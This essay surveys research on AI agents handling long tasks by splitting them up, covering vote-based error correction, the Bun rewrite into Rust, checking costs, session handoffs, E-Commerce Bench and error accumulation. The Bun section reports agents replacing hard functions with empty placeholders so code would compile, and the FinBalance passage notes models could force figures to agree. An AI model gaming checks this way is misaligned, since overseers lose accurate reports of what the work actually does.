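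The model still made mistakes, at a rate of roughly one in a thousand, so the system took votes. For each move it kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and the wrong votes all go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of getting the whole puzzle right is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. With *p* = 0.999 and no voting, that chance is practically zero. A lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9%.

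Voting helps only if the mistakes are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular position, more votes won't correct it. The researchers therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. These contained more mistakes than other answers, and keeping them led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even with these answers removed, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

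Each move took at least three votes, so the solution took over three million requests to the model. The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost rises a little faster than the number of moves. Making the pieces bigger is expensive because two answers agree only if they match exactly, and long lists of moves rarely do. By the researchers' formula, with one mistake in a thousand moves, asking for 10,000 moves per request instead of one would make the solution more than 10,000 times as expensive.

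The puzzle suits this method almost perfectly. The positions of the twenty disks fit on a line or two, and nothing else about the past matters. The puzzle is solved if every move is right, so the value of the whole follows from the pieces. Each piece is one move, so the boundaries are obvious. Meyerson and colleagues say that they took the definition of a step as given, and that discovering good ways to divide a task is an open problem. They also supplied the strategy, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out clear instructions at great length. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle, so the result is interesting mainly for the method.

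The method judges whether a move is right by agreement, without an outside test. This works because each position has one correct next move under the strategy, and the model nearly always finds it. But voting reinforces whichever answer is more common, even when that answer is a misjudgement. In the tomato example, suppose an agent has a 40% chance of seeing that the small order is better and otherwise goes for the lower price per can. By the same formula, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the small order only about 23% of the time.

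### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before a program runs, but switching to Rust meant translating 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that doing this by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Up to 64 agents working at once, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising them, did it in eleven days in May 2026. It cost about $165,000 at list prices.

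Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes Claude Fable 5, the model he used for much of the work. His account is therefore a company's report about its own product. The programmer Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new version is in use. He found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his own computer. Sumner is the only source for the cost, the time and the amount of supervision.

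He first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then went through the code and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. They did a trial on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers saw the changed code but none of the first agent's reasoning. A fourth agent made the corrections.

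None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which became the next tasks for the 64 agents. The agents then worked on the failing tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

The project came close to meeting the four conditions, largely because Sumner arranged it that way. He chose not to improve the design during the translation, so the old program could serve as an exact specification for the new one. An agent working on one file needed little more than that file and the two guides. Bun's tests, with over a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript and ran unchanged on the Rust version. Because the goal was to reproduce the same program in another language, passing those tests meant the work was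 nearly done. The files, error messages and failing tests divided the work into separate tasks.

Even so, the split needed a lot of attention. In the first minutes, agents that shared a working copy of the code began to undo or hide each other's changes, until Sumner banned the commands that caused this. He also wanted to divide the new program into about 100 separately compiled units, but many of these depended on each other in circles, so agents had to work out where the code should go and move it. When he asked for every unit to compile, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compile but don't do the work. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. He spent most of the eleven days reading output and correcting the process.

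The tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 new faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent put in a temporary number with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. The comment was in the right place, but nobody acted on it, so the number of long file names Bun could handle dropped from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

The translation might count as about three years of human work on METR's scale, although the latest measurements put agents at around a work week. That is impressive evidence for splitting, but only for a job with an end. Sumner himself decided to do the translation, as part of the ongoing role of looking after Bun. Rewrites have a terrible reputation, but the alternative was to go on fixing memory faults forever. Agents now do some of the maintenance. An automated tester sends them the faults it finds,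 and they propose repairs, which people review.

### The price of checking

In the Towers of Hanoi, checking every move was practical because machines did the checking too. In most workplaces a person checks the AI's work, and that person's time is expensive. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how a firm should divide work in that situation.

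Their firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. For each step, a worker either does it by hand or asks an AI to do it and checks the result, repeating this until the result is good. The firm can also let the AI do several steps in a row and have the worker check only the last. Such a *chain* saves checking time but fails more often, since every step in it has to succeed. If checking the last step takes time *t* and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, the expected cost is

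t / (q₁ · q₂ · …)

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| | Time by hand | Time to check the AI | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is judged separately, the worker should do the first two and the AI only the third, at a total cost of 35.4. If the AI does all three as a chain, the cost is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The AI gets the whole chain right only about one time in four, but letting it try again still costs less than stopping to check partway through. So a step the AI is bad at can end up in a chain because of the steps next to it.

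The order of the steps also affects how much of a job is worth handing to an AI. Suppose a job has four steps. The AI does two of them fairly well, and each of these takes 8 to do by hand and 6 to check, with a 70% chance that the AI succeeds. It does the other two badly, and they have the same figures as step 2 above. If good and bad steps alternate, doing everything by hand gives the lowest total, 28. If the two good steps are next to each other, the AI can do both before a single check, and the total falls to about 24.

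Demirer and colleagues found evidence consistent with this by combining Anthropic's records of what people use its AI for with descriptions of business processes and occupations. Steps done by AI are next to each other far more often than chance would produce. Similar steps in different workflows are more likely to be done by AI where the neighbouring steps are too, and workflows use less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations, but the results were similar for the business processes, whose order came from practitioners. The pattern doesn't prove that saved checking is the reason, because people who use AI for one step may keep using it for the next out of convenience.

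In the longer run, the firm can also decide where one worker's job ends and the next one's begins. Whoever takes over has to learn what has happened so far, which takes longer at some points than at others. A finished design or a signed specification is easy to pass on, but someone who takes over in the middle of a step has to reconstruct what the last person was thinking. Demirer and colleagues use this handover time to explain why professors wipe their own boards. Finding and instructing a lower-paid worker in the middle of a lecture would take more time than it saved.

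The kitchenware shop has at least one promising chain. An agent could read the sales figures, check the stock, mark what is running low and reorder it, and the owner could check the result once. But the saving from checking only once depends on being able to try again. Demirer and colleagues assume that a failed attempt loses only the time spent checking it, which is true of a report that someone can throw away. Once an order has gone to the supplier, the owner can't simply discard it, and if she checks it then, she only learns what she has bought. She would have to check the chain just before its last step, while the order is still a draft.

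## Can notes and handoffs carry what accumulates between tasks?

To draft the weekly order, the kitchenware shop's agent needs to know how many pans are left and how much money is in the bank. It should also know that the shop has promised a customer six pans by Saturday, and that this supplier usually lowers his price if nobody answers him for a day. All of this is state left by earlier tasks. The decomposition argument requires it to reach the agent through records, notes and handoffs, which convey some kinds of state much better than others.

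### Stock, promises and judgement

Stock and cash are *facts that the agent can look up*. It hardly needs notes for these, and a note is often worse than looking, because a note that 14 pans are left is wrong after the next sale, while the stock list stays correct. But looking things up takes time. In E-Commerce Bench, the simulated year of online shopkeeping, an agent that checks its bank balance, its warehouse and one store every morning spends 30 minutes of each 600-minute day on it, which Fan and colleagues put at more than 18 working days a year.

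The six pans are a *commitment*. Commitments include anything the shop owes other people or is owed by them, such as an unshipped order or a delivery that a supplier has confirmed. They are short and exact, so they fit easily into a note. But a note about Saturday only helps if the agent reads it before Saturday, and before it sells the last six pans to somebody else.

Knowing how the supplier bargains and what sells in November is *learned judgement*. Some of it consists of facts that nobody has written down, such as the lowest price a supplier has ever accepted, and a table can hold those. Other parts are harder to put into words. An experienced buyer may look at a pan and feel sure that it won't sell without being able to explain why. Even a good explanation may mean little to a reader who hasn't seen the hundred pans it is based on.

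### The saxophone and the lidar

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used a saxophone lesson to argue against relying on notes. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the result and adjusting. In his example, the teacher instead sends each child away at the first mistake, writes instructions based on what went wrong, and hands them to another child who has never held a saxophone. The teacher can keep improving the instructions, but none of the children will learn to play.

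Language models are in a similar position. Most of a model's knowledge is in its *weights*, the numbers learned during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Whatever an agent works out during a session reaches the next one only as text.

A comment on Ngo's 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI* makes a similar argument from engineering. The commenter had helped design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over how it worked, the commenter had built up a large set of private concepts specific to this device. Because of that earlier work, when someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, the commenter could begin within a second to list what would get better and worse, and then ways around the new problems, even if the question had never come up before.

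More generally, the commenter claims that knowledge in the weights can do things that knowledge in the context window can't. No text, however long, would turn the early language model GPT-2 into its much more capable successor GPT-3.

Ngo replied that the comparison wasn't fair. A month of new research on lidar is a one-month task, so on his scale it already requires a one-month AGI. Testing an AI on the exact questions an expert has been studying favours the expert. The commenter then narrowed the claim to say that what a person does during the month matters. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a month but might soon be easy for an AI, while a month of lidar research means building new concepts on top of one another. Ngo doubted even the book example, because a good reader also spends the month exploring a web of concepts.

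The narrower claim is more useful for thinking about shops. A year of selling kitchenware involves plenty of learning, but probably few concepts that are missing from the internet. The saxophone lesson also makes the agent seem less capable than it is, because each new child is a beginner, whereas a current model already knows a lot about retail. A closer comparison might be a professional who borrows a saxophone, finds a note in the case saying that the lowest key sticks and the reed is soft, and could play a concert that evening.

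The shop's agent also doesn't need to answer within a second. It can spend ten minutes on an offer and reread everything it has written about the supplier. The commenter might object that more time wouldn't help, but the argument they gave in the same exchange was about a model working without the expert's notes: if GPT-4 can't answer an expert's question about string theory in five minutes, it probably can't in a thousand years. The commenter also thought that programming tasks needing a few weeks of puzzling were beyond AI assistants, "current and future". That prediction looks less safe now that the task lengths METR measures have reached about a work week, although METR's tasks are mostly easier to check than lidar designs.

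One part of the argument does seem to apply to shops. The engineer could answer questions nobody had foreseen, whereas someone writing a note has to guess what will matter later. Suppose that in March the agent records the pan supplier's prices but not how long he took to reply. In October the owner wants to know whether the supplier can deliver before Christmas, and the notes don't help. A harness could keep the full history in a searchable archive, but the agent would still have to think to search it.

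### How a harness passes work from one session to the next

People who build harnesses for long tasks generally accept that the model will forget, and arrange the work around that. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide it among a manager, an executor and an auditor, each of them a separate run of a language model. A round goes like this:

1. The manager reads the original request and a written record of the state of the task. The record lists the requirements, the files produced so far and the facts discovered, and marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager can't see or touch the computer itself. It chooses one piece of work and writes a contract for it, with a goal, criteria for accepting the result, limits on what the executor may do, and any earlier findings that matter.
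2. The executor starts with a fresh context. It gets the request, the record and the contract, and has up to 30 minutes. Afterwards the harness discards everything it did and thought, except for a short report.
3. The auditor also starts fresh. It inspects the files or the screen directly and may not change anything. The executor's report can tell it where to look but doesn't count as proof.
4. The manager updates the record, marking work as completed only if the auditor has confirmed it. It then writes the next contract, asks the user a question or stops. There can be up to 25 rounds.

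This is like a shift change in which the incoming nurse checks the patient before signing the chart, because a false entry would mislead the staff on every later shift.

Ma and colleagues tried the loop on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix clicking on a screen with typing commands. Alibaba's model Qwen 3.7-Plus fully completed 51.8% of them in Claude Code alone and 80.7% with the loop wrapped around Claude Code. Its success rate also rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. The OSWorld comparison is less direct because the 2.8% is an official result from a setup in which the model acted on the computer differently.

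In one WeaveBench task, the model needed evidence from the network-analysis program Wireshark, but one of the program's windows had stopped responding. In the ordinary harness, the model noticed this but kept returning to the window for more than 400 steps. In the new one, the failure went into the record, and later executors concentrated on the evidence that was still missing. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. In the ordinary harness, the model had written the failure into its own growing history, so the information wasn't necessarily lost. A short record can apparently help even with information still in the context window.

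Keeping the record took few tokens. The manager used 2% to 8% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, while the auditor used 19% to 38%. The whole loop used 2.3 times as many tokens as Claude Code alone on WeaveBench, but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. Because the loop adds the record, the fresh starts and the independent check all at once, these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement comes from the record.

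Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) switched parts of a similar harness on and off in *OneDayAgent*. The harness splits a request into at most six subtasks and passes on the answer and files from each, but not the full history. When the context window is 90% full, it replaces older exchanges with a summary. At the end, it checks the result against the original request and adds what is missing. They tested it on 104 everyday tasks, such as writing a report from evidence collected on the web, and another AI model judged the results.

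| | Average score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task | Perfect scores | Scores of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor checking | 0.771 | 27.6 | 52 | 9 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 54 | 3 |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 58 | 5 |

Checking alone helped as much as splitting alone and added much less time. Doing both improved on the plain version by five percentage points and took almost twice as long, but the plain version still did better on 12 of the 104 tasks.

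The memory stayed on in all four versions. Zheng and colleagues explain that without it, the agent overflows its context or loses track, and can't finish. If so, work of this length requires some form of memory. But they give no scores for runs without it, and the table doesn't show how well the memory preserves what later subtasks need.

Both harnesses ran bounded tasks that lasted a few hours at most. The agent mainly had to carry forward which requirements it had met, where the files were and what it had found. These are facts and commitments, and the original request listed most of what the agent had to track. In a few hours, an agent has little time to learn which suppliers to trust.

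### A year of trading with twenty notes

E-Commerce Bench runs for much longer. The agent starts with ¥100,000 on a simulated Chinese marketplace and can run up to four online stores at a time. It bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and deals with returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are frauds that may inflate prices, deliver too little or send defective goods.

Fixed rules decide how much customers buy and which prices suppliers accept. A language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so an agent can't talk a supplier into selling below their limit. Because the rules are fixed, differences in the results come mostly from the agents rather than from luck in the market. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies for five simulated years each.

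The harness deletes old exchanges in batches of about 60,000 tokens without leaving a summary. The agent has this information from the start, so it can choose what to save in its twenty notes. Over the 90 simulated years, the harness made 1,495 deletions. Claude Opus 4.7 used text sparingly and lost about four full context windows of it per year, while GPT-5.5 lost 28.

Averaged across their runs, 15 of the 18 models still ended the year with more money than they started with. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about ¥1.43 million, and Anthropic's Fable 5 came second with ¥805,000. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. Qwen3.7-Max finished one run with ¥6,290 and another with ¥358,790 in the same market.

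Many agents kept a business growing while losing most of their history, but they hardly used notes to do it. Only 2.1% of their tool calls involved notes, including reading them. Kimi K2.6 used its notes about three times a year and never went bankrupt, although it did lose money. Much of the trading consisted of shipping orders, withdrawing revenue and putting goods on sale, and the simulation's tools report most of what an agent needs for that. The results may therefore reflect how little of its past a merchant needs on an ordinary day more than how much notes can carry.

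### What did we pay last time?

An agent buying the same item from the same supplier again should at least remember the best price it got before. No tool lists past deals, so it has to keep its own price history. The learning test in E-Commerce Bench measures how well agents do this.

The test places each price on a scale from 0, the lowest price the supplier would accept, to 1, the public reference price. For every repeat purchase, it measures how far the new price is above the lowest earlier one on this scale, counting improvements as zero. It averages these differences, then divides by the average for the same prices in random order. A ratio below 1 suggests that the agent held on to good prices or improved on them, and a ratio above 1 suggests that it lost them.

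Suppose a supplier would sell a kettle for as little as ¥60, and the reference price is ¥100. An agent buys it three times, for ¥70, ¥80 and ¥90. On a scale from 0 at ¥60 to 1 at ¥100, these prices are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The second purchase is therefore 0.25 worse than the best earlier one, and the third is 0.5 worse, for an average of 0.375. The same average over all six possible orders of the three prices is about 0.208, so the ratio of the agent's average to this one is 1.8. If the agent had paid ¥90, then ¥80, then ¥70, the ratio would be zero.

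The test covers 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers. The table shows the ratio next to the money each model made and how often it used its notes.

| Model | Average year-end assets (¥ thousand) | Bankrupt runs out of 5 | Uses of notes per run | Repeat-purchase ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 0 | 55 | 1.22 |
| Fable 5 | 805 | 0 | 34 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 2 | 135 | 1.04 |
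| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 0 | 70 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 0 | 38 | 0.83 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | 301 | 0 | 37 | 1.43 |
| Kimi K3 | 265 | 0 | 53 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 259 | 0 | 13 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 2 | about 18 | 1.27 |
| GLM 5.1 | 226 | 0 | 15 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 190 | 0 | 57 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 190 | 0 | 13 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 0 | 18 | 1.43 |
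| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (max) | 115 | 0 | 40 | 1.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 0 | 3 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47 | 0 | 28 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.86 |

Sixteen models have a ratio above 1. Fan and colleagues summarise this as no clear sign that these models pushed prices down, but fifteen of them did significantly worse than a random order of their own prices, so they tended to get a good price early and then pay more. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did clearly better than chance. The code is public, and it would be good for someone else to repeat the result, because the model comes from Alibaba, which also employs most of the people who built the test.

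An agent can have a bad ratio without wasting much money. Fable 5 has one of the worst ratios, but the prices it paid for any one item varied little. It overpaid by roughly 4% of the bargaining range per repeat purchase and was among the best bargainers overall.

The test's designers offer three possible reasons for the lack of learning. The harness deletes the messages that contained the old prices, the agents make little use of their notes, and the models' weights don't change during the year. All 90 runs had the same context window and the same allowance of twenty notes, so the results can't show which of these mattered or how the agents would have done without notes.

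Still, a list of the lowest prices should have fit in a single note. Across the 90 runs, agents bought 2,230 combinations of supplier and item more than once, or about 25 per run. An agent only had to write each price down and read it before the next negotiation, which takes no feel for the supplier. The saxophone argument therefore doesn't explain this failure, and the agents seem to have been poor at keeping notes.

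Models that used their notes more tended to do better. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between note use and year-end assets is about 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation between note use and good repeat prices is about 0.47. But stronger models may take more notes and also trade better for other reasons, and a run that ends in bankruptcy leaves less time for notes. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-best ratio but used its notes only 13 times a year.

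The prices might also have risen because haggling takes working time, and an agent with several busy stores could reasonably decide to do less of it than in January. The records don't include the supplier's opening quote for each new negotiation, which makes it harder to tell what the agent was responding to.

### What the agents kept track of

The agents almost always met commitments that a tool listed for them. Customers' orders expire if the merchant doesn't ship them within two days, and the harness can show which ones are waiting. In runs with any sales, each model shipped an average of more than 99% of its orders on time.

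They did worse at keeping track of what other people owed them. In one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen from a dishonest supplier, who confirmed the quantity. Six days later, it received a notice that 103 had arrived. No message showed the two numbers together, and the agent never compared its warehouse stock with its orders. It placed 17 orders with dishonest suppliers during the year. A one-line note of the quantity ordered would have exposed the fraud, but only if the agent had thought to check deliveries against it.

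The agent also has to count consecutive mornings with a negative bank balance, because ten in a row end the run in bankruptcy and no tool reports the count. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings, the agent had enough money in its marketplace account to cover the shortfall but hadn't transferred it to the bank.

Agents also repeated their own research. Of 2,180 searches for products and suppliers, 746 were identical to an earlier search in the same run. This was a minor problem, since the repeats took an average of 83 simulated minutes a year, and some may have been deliberate.

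Judging suppliers was harder to reduce to notes. Another time, GPT-5.5 bought twelve smartphones from a supplier of defective goods. Before ordering more, it checked for returns and correctly found none. It praised the phones' "clean return history" and ordered twenty more at a higher price. But only four phones had sold by then, and customers take three to seven days to return something. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the phones sold from the first batch. An accurate note of zero returns wouldn't have helped unless the agent also understood that it was too early to tell.

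The models differed greatly in how well they avoided frauds, but it isn't clear that this was because some learned more during the year. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered from only 4% of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.7%. But Opus made little use of its notes, and for 17 of the 18 models, deals with frauds made up a larger share of negotiations late in the year than early on. Opus's caution probably came mostly from its training. That is encouraging for an owner who wants an agent that is already a competent merchant, but less so for one who hopes the agent will get to know her particular suppliers.

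GPT-5.6 Sol lost little by being less careful. It paid fraudulent suppliers about ¥689,000 per run and still made the most money, partly because most of them delivered at least some usable goods. A merchant in this market could do very well without learning much about whom to trust. A small shop with one supplier of pans would be less able to absorb such mistakes.

Some failures had little to do with memory. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus opened four stores on the first day and soon spent three fifths of its money on stock. Twelve of its 24 orders during the run went to fraudulent suppliers. Most of the goods didn't sell. The daily storage fee rose from ¥74 in late January to ¥426 at the start of May, and the bank balance fell below zero on 2 May. The agent could have looked up the unsold stock and the shrinking balance on any morning in between, but by then a reminder of its purchases would have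 helped less than a way to get rid of the goods.

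## Do errors carry over from one task to the next?

The fourth premise of the decomposition argument is that an agent repairs its mistakes faster than they pile up. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of its tasks and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Its chance of completing 300 tasks without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At twelve tasks a day, the kitchenware shop reaches 300 in 25 days.

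Now suppose that the agent, or someone else, fixes 95% of the errors before they do any harm. Only one task in 2,000 then leaves an error behind, and the chance that 300 tasks leave no errors rises to 0.9995³⁰⁰, or 86%. For a full year of 4,380 tasks, the chance is still only 11%.

The same arithmetic has a more optimistic side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how many steps an agent can complete in a row with probability *s* if it gets each step right with probability *p*:

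H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up in a test of single tasks, makes the run ten times as long. But the formula relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the error rate stays constant, and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the run.

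### Toby Ord's half-life

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied this kind of reasoning to METR's data. He borrowed the idea of a *hazard rate*, which is the chance that something fails in the next moment given that it hasn't failed yet. Ord suggested that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a human would need for the task. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so the 50% time horizon would be the agent's half-life. With a horizon of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

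S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours, roughly what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview on software tasks, would complete a 32-hour task a quarter of the time. It would complete 160 hours of work, or ten half-lives, about once in 1,024 tries. The jobs in the kitchenware shop take 83 minutes a day, so 160 hours is nearly four months of running the shop. The agent's chance of running it for a year without failure would be about one in three billion.

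A constant hazard makes sense if a long task is a series of steps and failing any one of them fails the whole. It is also the simplest assumption, and Ord treated it as the default until someone had evidence against it. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that Gus Hamilton had found such evidence. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds a parameter *k*:

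S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every AI model that Hamilton examined had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6. Newer models had lower hazards throughout, but about the same *k* as older ones. Humans had a *k* of about 0.37, so their risk of failing falls faster as they get further into a task.

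Here is what the formula gives for three workers with the same 16-hour horizon:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.3% | 95.6% | 88% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard raises the chance of success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. It could also make splitting a long task riskier because, according to *on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, each fresh agent would start again at the high initial failure rate. A single agent would complete a 160-hour task 6% of the time. If the task were split into 960 ten-minute jobs, each done by a fresh agent with a 95.6% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be practically zero.

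That comparison deserves little weight, though, because METR's data come from different tasks, some of which are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent's hazard were constant within each task, but higher on some tasks than on others. Its average success would still fall more slowly than a single half-life implies, because nearly all the successes at great lengths would come from the easier kind of task. In that case, a fresh start would not make the agent more likely to fail.

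The data also provide little information about short jobs. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's Weibull curve, but their estimates of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Claude Opus 4.5 also surprised him. Its 80% horizon is very short compared with its 50% horizon, so he expected its *k* to be closer to the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other AI agents.

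### Errors that don't end the work

A half-life model assumes that the first unrepaired error ends the run. That suits a test with a pass mark, but an ongoing job can continue after an error. In E-Commerce Bench, agents bought from frauds and overpaid for goods all year, but few went bankrupt. An error can still cause problems when later tasks rely on it. If an agent enters 41 pans in the stock list instead of 14, it doesn't reorder, and then it promises a customer pans that aren't there.

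For a role, it is more useful to ask how much of the time the agent works from sound records. In the simplest model, the records are either sound or corrupted. Each task has a chance *c* of corrupting sound records and a chance *r* of repairing corrupted ones. In the long run the two kinds of change balance, which gives

share of the time that the records are sound = r / (r + c)

If each task has a 1% chance of corrupting sound records and a 5% chance of repairing corrupted ones, the records are sound 83% of the time. If the chance of repair is 0.5%, they are sound only 33% of the time, although the agent is just as good at avoiding new errors. With the 5% chance of repair, an error lasts 20 tasks on average, or less than two days in the kitchenware shop. With the 0.5% chance, it lasts 200 tasks, or nearly 17 days.

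Only the ratio of *c* to *r* matters, so making errors ten times rarer helps as much as repairing them ten times faster. But a test of single tasks measures only *c*, and a short trial reveals little about *r*. If both agents start with sound records, the fast repairer's records have a 91% chance of being sound after one day, and the slow repairer's have an 89% chance. After 25 days, the chances are 83% and 34%.

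Unlike records in the model, real records can be wrong in several places at once. The model also assumes that old errors are as easy to repair as new ones and that corrupted records don't cause new errors. If either assumption is false, the slow repairer does even worse.

Agents can introduce errors into records just by maintaining them. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the errors agents made when they kept memory files for accounting problems. Most often they left transactions out, but they also entered some twice and invented others. In one file, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a payment with the note "sandwich", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned one.

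### A year of bookkeeping

In 2025 Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers, tested what happens when errors can build up for a year. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used twelve months of financial data from a real subscription software company with millions of dollars in revenue. AI models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of human accountants.

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants'. Later, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models put transactions in the wrong category, or recorded them before working out what the source data meant, and then struggled to correct the entries. Once there were enough errors, the models stopped trying to correct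 them, which led to more errors. In terms of the two-state model, *r* fell when there were more errors to correct.

Twelve monthly errors of 1%, all in the same direction, would add up to about 12%. The larger figure suggests that the errors grew faster than that, but one company's books are not enough to establish the exact pattern. The models are also more than a year old.

Newer accounting tests use current models but mostly cover one close of the books at a time. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), each task takes place in a fictional company frozen at the end of a month. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, and no model succeeded in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks. The tasks are much harder than paying an invoice, since experienced accountants wrote them to resemble their own work, but one kind of failure would matter in any business. According to Mercor's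 *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, a model might find a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of the final journal entry or contradict it.

An agent that does this in January will start February with errors in its books. APEX-Accounting can't measure the effect on February, because every attempt begins with the same clean records.

*FinBalance* (2026) provides some evidence that models can repair their errors when a program points out inconsistencies in their work. Models had to prepare a balance sheet from a set of documents, and the best got it exactly right 46% of the time. In a second version, an ordinary program compared each model's balance sheet with the one implied by the model's journal entries and reported the differences for each section. The model could then revise its work once. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points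 in three model families. Better instructions alone didn't raise it nearly as much.

So models can repair many of their errors once they know where the figures disagree. But some of the document sets contain deliberate contradictions, which the model is supposed to flag. When a model misses one, the program still sends back the differences, and the model could make the figures agree instead of questioning the documents.

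### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very easy task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

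After giving a wrong total, the model was still marked correct on the next turn if it added the next number correctly. Its accuracy on single turns fell anyway as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With no wrong totals, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more wrong totals they put in, the further accuracy fell.

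They call this *self-conditioning*. They say it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Larger models were no less prone to it. Models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, and could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

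Reasoning before acting, as current agents generally do, may not stop errors from carrying over. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. When the context contained failed attempts, performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts contained errors with a similar structure. The effect persisted even with outside feedback or after the model had successfully checked itself. Special training and cleaning up the context helped only partly.

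The two results may be compatible. Each turn of the adding task is a new and very simple problem, whereas a model that has a failed attempt at the same problem to work from can copy the wrong approach. A shop has both kinds of job. Today's refund has little to do with yesterday's, but the third message to the pan supplier builds on the first two.

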